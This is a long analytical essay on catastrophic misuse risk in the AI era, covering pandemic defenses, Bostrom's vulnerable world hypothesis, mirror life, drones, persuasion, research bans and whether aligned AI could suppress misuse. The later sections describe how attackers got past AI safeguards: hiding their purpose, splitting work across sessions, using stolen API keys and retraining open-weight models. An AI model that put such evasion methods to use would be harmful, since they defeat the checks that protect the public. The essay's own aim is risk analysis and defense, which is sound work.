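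$$\frac{15}{4 \times 3 \times 1.5} = \frac{15}{18} \approx 0.83$$

A disease with a reproduction number of 18, the top of the range for measles, would end up at exactly 1. Buterin's factors are illustrations, and the last two depend on tools that are not in general use. He imagines sensors that detect an infection within hours, before people pass it on.

The calculation also assumes that the measures reach everyone. Suppose a measure reduces transmission by a factor of $f$ where people use it, but covers only a share $c$ of all transmission. The fraction of transmission that remains is

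$$1 - c\left(1 - \frac{1}{f}\right)$$

Multiplying this fraction for the three measures gives the following reproduction numbers.

| Coverage of each measure | Disease starting at 15 | Disease starting at 6 | Disease starting at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 95% | 1.08 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 2.05 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 5.21 | 2.08 | 1.04 |

To stop a disease in which each case initially infects 15 other people on average, each measure has to cover nearly 97% of transmission, which is unrealistic for almost any public health program. Coverage of 80% stops a disease that starts at 6 infections per case, and 50% nearly stops one that starts at 3, roughly like the original strain of Covid.

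The table still assumes that the three measures have gaps in different places, but a family that can't afford an air filter may also be unable to stay home from work. If each measure covers 90% of transmission but all of them miss the same 10%, the disease with a starting reproduction number of 15 falls to 2.25 instead of 1.37. It would spread even faster if unprotected people mostly met one another, as they would in a country that had adopted none of the measures.

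The measures can also interfere with one another. Quarantine moves much of the remaining transmission into homes, so if the good air filters are in offices, they prevent fewer infections than Buterin's factor of 4 implies.

Adding more layers of defense can make up for some of these gaps. With 80% coverage, the reproduction number of the disease that starts at 15 falls to 2.05. If people also wore respirators during 60% of the remaining exposure, and the respirators cut that exposure tenfold, the reproduction number would fall to about 0.94.

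Even if defenses such as cleaner air fail to stop a disease, they could slow it enough for a vaccine to arrive in time. Suppose each round of infection takes five days. At a reproduction number of 15, 100 cases would lead to more than a billion new infections in the sixth round, after a month. At a reproduction number of 1.37, the sixth round would have about 650 new infections. Even after 100 days, when CEPI hopes to have a vaccine ready, each round would have only about 50,000.

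### Plans for an unknown pathogen

An attacker can choose or alter the pathogen, so defenses that don't depend on identifying the pathogen in advance are especially valuable. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Defense | Does it work against an unknown pathogen? | Time to put in place |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Partly, if software can predict what new sequences do | Months, if companies have to do it |
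| Untargeted sequencing | Yes | One to two years for a basic national network |
| Respirators | Yes, if it spreads through the air | Days from a stockpile, months from factories |
| Cleaner indoor air | Yes, if it spreads through the air | A day for one room, years for a country |
| Vaccines and drugs | Mostly no | At least 100 days, then months to make and deliver enough |

The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt based a plan on this distinction in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected that within a decade, tens of thousands of people would have the skill and information to start a pandemic, possibly with several pathogens at once, and he thought vaccines would be too slow to stop such an attack. He wanted to delay attackers by screening DNA and limiting dangerous research, detect any new pathogen with untargeted sequencing, and protect people with respirators and germicidal light. Esvelt is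 as worried about attackers as Amodei is, but he expects much more from physical defenses.

In a 2025 interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who directs biosecurity grants at the foundation Coefficient Giving, questioned the common belief that attackers have the advantage in biology. He argued that a pathogen has to reach its victim physically, and that changing its genes doesn't help it pass through a good filter. His plan starts with cheap respirators and ways to keep pathogens out of buildings, followed by better detection and medical treatments. He thinks much of this is simple and cheap enough to prepare without waiting for governments.

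OpenAI's plan relies more on AI. It has five parts: giving trusted defenders access to its models, speeding up drugs and vaccines, building early-warning systems, improving diagnosis and response, and measuring the results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how AI can help it find better treatment candidates, and CEPI has access to GPT-Rosalind to support its 100-day goal. OpenAI has also funded an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*.

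Most of this work speeds up research and analysis, but the slowest steps are usually running trials, building factories and installing equipment. OpenAI acknowledges that biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. It also mentions respirators and clean air, but in less detail than medicine. Its plan consists of commitments, so it can't yet show how much faster any defense will arrive.

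These plans overlap with Amodei's view. He also wants cleaner air and better protective equipment, and Esvelt also wants to keep attackers from getting what they need. The two differ mainly over how much society will build in time. Covid is evidence for Amodei's pessimism, because it killed millions of people and most countries still did little afterward to clean the air in their buildings. But some physical defenses are much easier to put in place than others. A government could buy respirators for its essential workers in a year or two, perhaps within the adaptation buffer, and so keep food, power and hospitals running while it worked on slower defenses.

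Filters and respirators protect mainly against diseases that spread through the air. They would do little against one that spread through food, water or insects. They also may not be enough against mirror life, which is made up of organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Some scientists fear these organisms could spread through the whole environment.

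## Attacks for which no technical defense is in sight

Some kinds of attack may never have a good technical defense. Mirror bacteria would probably be the worst, because even though doctors could treat some infected people, there would be no way to treat every forest and ocean. If making these bacteria ever became cheap, the risk of catastrophe would stay high unless governments and scientists could keep everyone from doing it.

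A threat can lack a good defense for three reasons, which have different effects on the residual risk, the yearly risk that remains after defenses mature.

If nobody knows how to stop an attack even in principle, an attempt may be as likely to succeed in fifty years as it is today. The risk then falls only if fewer people can attack or fewer want to.

If a defense exists but costs far more than the attack, it reduces the risk wherever someone pays for it. Attackers can still choose unprotected targets, so the remaining risk depends on how much harm they can do there.

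When people can't install a working defense everywhere in time, partial protection helps more against an attack that doesn't spread by itself. Replacing every vulnerable controller in a power grid might take twenty years, but each replacement helps and the job eventually ends. But if people protect only half the world against an organism that reproduces in the wild, the organism can still grow in the other half.

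### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck rather than care.

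Bostrom's main example is a different history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb turned out to require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough to make one. In that world, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them what the danger was. If the government had closed every physics department, the students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Nobody could have collected all the glass and metal either. Bostrom expects that people would have destroyed many cities, for revenge or ransom or just to see what would happen.

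Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and human motives vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

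In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers an easy method of attack and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable. If no protection is possible and the method is never forgotten, the world is permanently vulnerable. The window hypothesis is true only if the vulnerabilities AI opens will close.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, which is more than a billion people, or a cut in world output of more than half for over a decade. A technology that let terrorists kill a million people every few years would not count as a black ball, but it would still make the window hypothesis false.

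The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had not seen a data series showing the trend people often warn about, in which guns, germs, planes and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. This is a good reply to claims that the danger has been growing steadily, but a weaker one to the urn argument, which holds that a single new technology could suddenly make catastrophe possible. Deaths from nuclear weapons showed no trend before August 1945.

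### Nielsen's argument about understanding

Michael Nielsen's "recipes for ruin" are roughly black balls that an ordinary person could use. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that AI far more capable than people could quickly find recipes that might otherwise have taken centuries to discover.

Nielsen thinks deep understanding of nature is always useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine, materials and computers, and to nuclear weapons. He doesn't think humanity could have had the benefits alone. An AI that understands biology well enough to cure diseases will therefore also be able to work out how to cause them. Its developer can train it not to share such knowledge, but other people can undo the training or build a similar AI without that training.

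Nielsen concludes that people worry too much about whether AI will escape human control. He thinks the destructive power AI gives to whoever directs it matters more, because a perfectly obedient AI is still dangerous if it obeys a doomsday cult. He suspects that research on controlling AI increases the danger by making AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development.

One objection to Nielsen's argument is that deep understanding also reveals defenses. He replies, correctly, that a defense is not guaranteed for every weapon, but this does not mean that attackers will come out ahead. His argument is a good reason to think that cheap ways to cause catastrophe may exist and that alignment alone would not remove them, but it provides little evidence of how likely they are.

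### Mirror life

All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" components. In a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, all of these molecules would be reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, and some of them had long hoped to do so.

Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, which would be reversed in mirror bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues therefore expect, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), that mirror bacteria could evade many of the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to eat them. The scientists, most of whom were skeptical at first, could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including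 humans.

They considered several countermeasures, such as mirror-image antibiotics and resistant crops, which might protect some people and places. But nobody could spread them through the whole environment quickly enough to stop bacteria multiplying and evolving there. In a talk on possible drugs and vaccines, Wang (2026) likewise said that these would be extremely difficult to provide for people, farms and ecosystems even if they worked. The difficulty with mirror life is therefore mostly in deploying countermeasures widely enough, since a patient saved by a mirror-image antibiotic could still starve if the crops died.

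Scientists disagree about how real the danger from mirror life is. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop where participants held varied views about the threat and said that significant evidence was lacking. One of them suggested that natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-replicating mirror organism. Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life* describes a study which found that mirror microbes would struggle to survive in nature because they could not use ordinary food. Adamala and colleagues had addressed this objection in 2024, arguing that common bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness and that many natural environments contain enough of them. Nobody should run the most direct test, which would be to release a mirror bacterium.

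No terrorist could make a mirror organism today. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments, but it is getting closer. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that further progress could reduce the cost and widen the range of people who might try. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that AI may speed up this progress, although current models predict mirror molecules poorly because there is little data to train them on.

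### Cheap autonomous drones

A small drone that can carry explosives costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, and AI increasingly lets drones find their targets without a pilot. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to attack bombers at several air bases.

Defenders already have nets, guns, jammers and interceptors that work to some extent against drones, but putting them everywhere would be expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker spends $100,000 on drones and that protecting one crowded place costs $1 million a year. A country with 10,000 such places would have to spend $10 billion a year to protect them all, which is 100,000 times the attacker's one-time expense.

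This gap could narrow. Ukraine at first shot down some Russian attack drones with missiles that cost many times more than the drones, but by 2025 it was also using interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. The defense analyst Paul Scharre argued in 2017 that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the smallest drones and that the costs favored people defending a fixed place, though this is less reassuring for a parade than for an office building.

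One small drone can kill a few people, so a catastrophe that killed thousands would usually take a great many drones, along with explosives that are hard to get. Ukraine's intelligence service needed about a year and a half to prepare its drone attack. The remaining risk from small groups with drones is probably mostly of attacks that kill dozens or hundreds. Automated factories could change this if they made swarms cheap and nobody checked who was buying them.

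### Large-scale persuasion

AI can hold millions of private conversations at once and adapt each one to the person it is talking to. Of the three threats, persuasion at this scale is the one that may have no technical defense even in principle. A defense would have to stop harmful persuasion and let everything else through, but no property of a message reliably separates the two. People can manipulate others with true statements, and the same false claim may be a lie from one person and an honest mistake from another. Verifying who sent a message or limiting fake accounts would prevent some deception, but it wouldn't prevent persuasion.

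AI models can change people's minds. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months, so defenders can use the technology too. But in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Neither team tested whether AI could persuade anyone to commit violence.

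Propaganda has contributed to mass killing before. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, a radio station urged listeners to kill members of the Tutsi minority, and the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that its broadcasts caused about a tenth of the participation in the violence. But the station was helping a campaign that already had militias and much of the government behind it, and a small group with a persuasive AI would have neither.

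Persuasion by itself is unlikely to kill thousands of people, although nobody knows how to block it. It is more dangerous when combined with other threats. For example, it could help an attacker recruit someone with laboratory skills or convince people to refuse a vaccine during an outbreak.

### Controlling materials and equipment

Control of nuclear materials is the best precedent for living with a weapon that nobody can reliably stop. Knowing how to design a bomb is not the main obstacle to building one. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a method so simple that he didn't want to describe it, and the book that quoted him prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) attributes this to how hard the material is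 to produce and to the treaty that controls its distribution. He calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive.

As a result, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom knows of no other group believed ever to have had one. But this precedent depends on the fact that nuclear weapons happen to need ingredients that can be controlled. If they could be made from glass, metal and batteries, controlling the ingredients would not have been possible.

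Drone motors and batteries are everyday goods, so governments have to rely on controlling explosives. Persuasion needs only a model and an internet connection. For now, mirror life is easier to restrict, as uranium is, because it requires molecules that few laboratories can make and almost nobody wants for other purposes. Adamala and colleagues recommend that nobody produce a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and that authorities consider monitoring purchases of some mirror-image building blocks. At the National Academies workshop, a participant suggested drawing the line earlier, at the creation of a mirror ribosome (the machine that makes a cell's proteins). Others were unsure how close that would bring anyone to a living organism.

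These controls will be harder to enforce if making mirror molecules becomes routine, because inspectors will have far more laboratories to watch. Helen Toner described this weakness with her image of shrinking uranium.

### What deterrence can do

Some people don't care about punishment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. The cult made the nerve agent sarin and killed dozens of people in several attempted chemical and biological attacks. Nielsen notes that most similar groups have been less competent than Aum, and fears that AI will give such groups the skill they lacked.

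Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this way, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He estimates that halving their number might reduce the risk from a black ball by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization with a new technology. If the number required is between one and 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the number of willing people would prevent the disaster in only about 7.5% of cases.

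That estimate is about technologies that anyone can use. Deterrence is much more useful when attacks are rare, as this table shows for attacks where one success is a catastrophe.

| Successful attacks expected per year | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving the number of attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Deterring half of the attackers halves the risk in the top row but barely reduces it in the bottom row. Controls on materials therefore make deterrence more effective by keeping the number of capable people small. The only general solution Bostrom finds for the bottom row is surveillance close enough to stop nearly every attempt.

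### Agreed bans on research

Bostrom thinks it is hopeless to try to stop technological development in general, but sensible to avoid particular lines of research, such as easier ways to enrich uranium. Szilard's dilemma is that anyone proposing to ban such research has to explain why, and the explanation may reveal the dangerous idea.

Mirror life avoids much of this dilemma because it is still so difficult to make that a public warning gives little help to anyone who wants to try. A ban would also block little useful work. Mirror molecules may be useful as medicines, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria, and Adamala and colleagues don't want to restrict that work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* suggests that biology funders restrict money for high-risk mirror research and require a risk assessment with every proposal.

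It is unclear whether anyone is trying to make a mirror organism. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the scientists behind the 2024 warning don't believe anyone is. But some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell, according to *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND. A scientist who rejects the warnings or believes the risks are controllable might try, as might a government that mistakes mirror life for a usable weapon.

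Kalra and colleagues want action before the first mirror organism exists, because containment and defense might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. They see few reliable warning signs that would let governments wait. They recommend that the United States openly seek a ban, starting with China and other scientific powers, and commit never to create mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. Secret research or an agreement among allies alone could start the race that the ban is meant to prevent.

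A ban can keep the yearly risk low, but it has to work indefinitely, and even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over a century. By contrast, a patched flaw in Firefox stays patched without further agreement between governments.

### Dispersal and refuges

If people can't stop an attack, they can sometimes keep it from reaching everyone. Spreading people, hospitals and food supplies over many places limits the damage an attacker can do with drones or a single bomb. It does little against persuasion, which can reach people wherever they have a phone.

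A refuge is a place that can cut itself off from the outside world. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and had very few Covid deaths until most adults were vaccinated. It needed to stay closed only until a vaccine was available. A refuge from mirror bacteria might have to keep them out permanently and grow its own food under cover, because the bacteria could persist in the soil and water outside. Such refuges could help humanity survive, but they would not prevent a catastrophe if most people were outside them.

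### Offsetting a weak defense with a strong one

Vitalik Buterin, who wants society to speed up protective technologies, argues that strong defense in one field can offset weak defense in another. This is true if an attack depends on both fields. If an AI persuaded ten people to release an airborne virus, clean air and respirators could still keep the virus from spreading far, even though nobody had a defense against the persuasion. Similarly, secure software makes it harder to hijack a company's delivery drones.

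A strong defense doesn't stop an attack that avoids it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 1% from ordinary pathogens, 0.5% from hacking and 0.1% from mirror life. Eliminating the first two would cut the total from 1.6% to 0.1%, but more spending on software security would not reduce the remaining 0.1% unless attackers needed to break into a computer first.

Bostrom's similar idea, differential technological development, is that people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, because the order of inventions matters. He accepts that if destruction still has the advantage after all technology has matured, this approach only buys time. Nielsen points out that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has solved the problem of getting markets to pay for safety. It is largely a public good, so companies supply too little of it.

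### Nature or ignorance

Nielsen once thought that the laws of physics determined whether recipes for ruin exist. He now thinks it also depends on circumstances and on the order in which people invent things. A germ that devastates one population may be harmless to another with immunity, and long-range missiles are less of a threat to a country that built an effective shield first. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people had invented. A cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth would qualify, though he finds that implausible. He considers self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings a more serious possibility.

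Drones are hard to defend against mostly because of current prices and engineering, which will probably improve. Persuasion poses a more fundamental difficulty, because better science won't produce an agreed line between manipulation and argument. Countermeasures against mirror life are inadequate because of the planet's size, which is fixed, but scientists don't yet know whether mirror bacteria could thrive outside a laboratory.

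People have often been wrong about what is impossible. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) warns against confusing "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". He grew up expecting disaster from overpopulation and the ozone hole, and both problems turned out to be manageable.

People can also be unaware of a danger because they don't yet know enough science to find it. Nielsen imagines a planet with deserts of magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they knew enough chemistry, one of them could start a fire that fed on both the sand and the air and burned everything in its path. The planet's long history without fire would be no evidence of safety, because random natural processes can miss a dangerous combination that someone who understands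 the chemistry can search for directly.

AI-driven research could help with both kinds of ignorance. It might produce much cheaper drone interceptors, or better estimates of how mirror bacteria would feed and spread. But it could also make mirror life easier to create, so it matters which projects researchers choose. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules and developing ways to detect mirror bacteria, neither of which requires creating mirror bacteria.

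## Whether aligned AI could suppress misuse

AI companies already stop some attackers by training models to refuse dangerous requests and banning people who misuse them. Neither measure works on someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. Aligned AI could still protect people from such an attacker by helping to build defenses or helping the police. But many defenses take years to install, and policing that stopped nearly every attempt would require surveillance that governments could easily abuse.

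The claim that aligned AI will end misuse can refer to any of four routes.

| Route | What it needs | Does it work on an attacker with an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Models refuse harmful requests | A model that can tell what a request is for | No, once the attacker removes the safeguards |
| Developers detect and report abusers | Access to users' conversations, and police who act on reports | No, because the developer sees nothing |
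| AI invents defenses and helps install them | Money, factories and often years of work | Yes, wherever the defense is in place |
| AI helps authorities find and stop attackers | Data about what people do, and legal power to act on it | Sometimes, if the attacker buys materials or leaves other traces |

### Refusing harmful requests

Refusals work best when users are open about what they want. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). But attackers who expect a refusal hide their purpose.

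Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers. The group used one copy of Claude to write guidance software, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all of them. The group had concealed what the software was for and split the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the plan. It test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude to help find out why.

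Some harmful projects consist almost entirely of ordinary requests. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and write emails asking for prices, and Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane on its own.

Biology is harder still, because the same experiment can serve medicine or a weapon. The report includes five cases in which researchers' work could have had both uses, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the scientists obscured the purpose of their research, and Anthropic withheld their names partly because it was unsure of their aims. If investigators can't tell what a scientist intends, a model that has to answer within seconds will often guess wrong.

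A developer can avoid guessing users' intentions by refusing everyone. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons, whatever the user's age or reason for asking (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). Users then gain nothing by lying about their purpose, but a historian gets the same limited answer as someone planning an attack. This is tolerable for a narrow subject like past shootings, but refusing all help with growing cells would seriously hamper honest biologists, who do it every day.

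Apart from one case of distillation, none of the cases in Anthropic's report involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic says the extra safeguards on these models make them much less useful to hackers. That is plausible, but the report covers only misuse that Anthropic caught, so it would omit anyone who evaded those safeguards undetected.

Attackers can also stop depending on the company. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni group, it had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. A Chinese researcher who was developing software to target air defenses used Claude but also ran a separate model on an internal network. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model is also cheap. Nielsen cites an experiment by Kevin Esvelt in which a few hundred dollars of additional training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to produce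 a pandemic agent.

### Detecting and reporting abusers

A developer can sometimes spot an attack long before the police could. Governments and United Nations investigators have usually reconstructed secret weapons programs from recovered hardware, after the weapons were built. Anthropic found the Yemeni program while its members were still writing the software, and shared what it knew with governments and other companies.

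Dangerous users are a small share of the accounts that AI companies ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for all kinds of violations, including use from countries where it does not offer its models. AI Productivity's *What Anthropic's Red Team Found Analyzing 832 Malicious AI Accounts* reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The increase may reflect more ambitious attackers or improvements in Anthropic's ability to recognize them.

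Nobody knows what share of attackers AI companies miss, but the companies could estimate it by comparing their records. If Anthropic found 100 groups of attackers that also used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had independently found 20 of them, OpenAI would be catching about a fifth of such groups. The true share caught would probably be lower, because a group careless enough for one company to notice is also easier for the other to notice.

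Banned attackers can return through someone else's account. A French-speaking hacker who targeted European political parties worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI account. Members of a criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Anthropic describes a trade in stolen access, in which brokers and resellers switch to a new key when an old one stops working. But one hacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time, so companies can still protect their most restricted models much better than their ordinary ones.

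Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI's software flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others, and human reviewers can go to the police if they judge the threat imminent. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at a school.

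OpenAI says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher standard for contacting the police. Victims and their families have sued, alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled a recommendation to alert the police (Bond 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies the allegation. Nobody has shown that alerting the police would have prevented the shooting.

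OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, though Bot Mutiny points out that the company gave no breakdown. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of the threats were real or whether the police stopped anyone.

The law can discourage companies from looking for threats at all. The lawyer Jung (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, warns that under Korean law a company may face a negligence claim if it stays silent about a threat and a privacy claim if it reports one. A company that screens conversations may also bear more responsibility than one that never looks. Clear rules about when to report would remove some of this incentive not to look, but they would not help with attackers whose conversations no company can read.

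### Shulman's "many other things"

In the most optimistic view, aligned AI would offer much more protection than refusals and bans. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes a 2022 comment by the researcher Carl Shulman, who thinks it quite likely that the rate of existential catastrophe "approaches zero within a few centuries" if civilization survives. The sixth of his seven reasons is that aligned AI "blocks threats from misaligned AI (and many other things)". The seventh is that advanced technology allows stable policies. For example, the same AI police systems could enforce treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

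Shulman does not say what the "many other things" in the list are, but misuse is an obvious candidate. The main argument is that if trustworthy AI systems already run the economy and the armed forces, a newly built rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered and have no spare resources with which to grow. Governments mostly hold a monopoly on force today, and with so many AI police they could enforce it far more firmly.

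This is a good argument about a rogue AI that has to build up its strength, but a weaker one about a person with a pathogen, because the police would have to stop that person before the release. Shulman's second reason addresses this danger better. He expects cheap and ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilization to make civilization immune to biological threats, so physical defenses would provide most of the protection.

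The claim also allows for a great deal of harm. "A few centuries" is a long time to wait for safety, and the rate of existential catastrophe could be near zero even if attacks killed a million people every decade.

### Rethink Priorities' 18 premises

David Bernard, writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, broke a strong version of this argument into 18 premises. In that version, existential risk is high now, mainly because of misaligned AI, but aligned AI would reduce it to a very low level and keep it there. Humanity's future would then be so long and good that protecting it matters far more than anything else people could do.

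Five of the premises concern how aligned AI would make people safe:

- It can solve the other existential risks.
- It eliminates the risk from misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Bad actors never control an AI that faithfully follows its developers' aims.
- No unknown danger catches humanity unprepared.

Rethink Priorities describes two ways an aligned AI could deal with biological weapons. If technology turns out to be neutral or to favor prevention, defenses could work. If it favors attack, AI would have to stop people from using the weapons. The report finds that existing evidence can't settle whether biology will favor attack, and that stopping people might be politically unacceptable if it took too much monitoring.

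The 18 premises don't include the claim that aligned AI will be deployed widely enough to protect everyone. The closest premise is that companies and governments will have strong incentives to deploy AI, but its purpose is to explain why dangerous systems might get out. This gap is serious for misuse because a warehouse or a waterworks may lack the motive or the money to install the defenses that an AI model designs, even if a company has good reason to sell the model.

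Keeping the risk low indefinitely also requires that the AI's aims not drift over many generations of models and that nobody corrupt it. Rethink Priorities considers this problem important enough to need much more research.

The report suggests that a reasonable credence in the whole argument is probably under 1%, because many uncertain claims would all have to be true. For example, 18 independent premises that each have a 75% chance of being true have only a 0.56% chance of all being true. Bernard warns against taking such numbers seriously. The premises are related, since an AI that could solve other risks would probably also be good at stopping misaligned AI, and some premises may not be necessary.

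Much of the list has nothing to do with misuse. Seven premises are about how good the future would be and how much that should count morally, including whether animals will suffer in it and whether humanity will meet aliens. Five more are about the danger from misaligned AI. The table extends Bernard's illustration to the remaining premises.

| Premises counted | Each 50% likely | Each 75% likely | Each 90% likely |
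|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.0004% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Without the 7 about the future's value | 0.05% | 4% | 31% |
| Also without the 5 about misaligned AI | 2% | 18% | 53% |

Someone can therefore give the whole argument a probability under 1% and still think aligned AI has a fair chance of suppressing misuse. Misuse risk also only has to become much lower, which is easier than falling almost to zero.

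Leaving out morality shortens the argument, but the premises that remain are the ones Bernard trusts least. Replying to a reader, he wrote that his credences felt "most fragile" on the claim that AI would greatly reduce risk, especially on whether it would be capable enough and stay aligned. He thought the least plausible premise in that group was that there are no unknown dangers.

### Aligned with whom

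An AI that faithfully serves its user will also serve a user who wants to kill people. Rethink Priorities includes terrorist groups among the bad actors who might control such a system. To prevent such misuse, developers train their models to follow the developer's rules even when a user objects. But anyone who has the weights can choose the rules, and the same training can make a model obey an attacker's rules.

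Nielsen thinks alignment is unstable if it requires models to withhold some truths. "Understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal with a clear test of success, whereas deciding which truths a model should withhold is a complicated social question that armies, open-source groups and people who dislike any restriction on knowledge will answer differently. He therefore expects unrestricted systems to be easier to build than restricted ones.

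Because an aligned AI in a government laboratory does not change what an attacker's model will do, it helps only by making the attack fail or by getting someone to stop the attacker. Nielsen concludes that unless one organization with aligned AI gains totalitarian dominance, other parties will also build powerful AI, and some of their aims will conflict. He hopes that new forms of governance could avoid both outcomes.

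### Bostrom's preventive policing

In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, Nick Bostrom also argued that if there were an easy way to devastate civilization, the world would need preventive policing good enough to catch almost anyone preparing to use it. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and a human officer watches whenever something looks suspicious. Bostrom calculated that if this cost $140 per person each year, the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its economic output. He warned that surveillance on this scale could help a tyrant.

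AI would let such a system watch everyone, which no government could hire enough people to do. Accuracy is a harder problem. Suppose that one person in a million is preparing a catastrophic attack, or about 8,000 people worldwide. If the AI detects 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, it flags about 8 million innocent people and still misses 80 attackers. Officers could quickly clear most of the innocent, but they would have about a thousand false alarms for each real attacker it flagged. Companies already make mistakes when they enforce rules on millions of people. Anthropic reversed 42,000 of its bans in the first half of 2026, about 11% of those that users appealed, and a mistaken ban does much less harm than a mistaken arrest.

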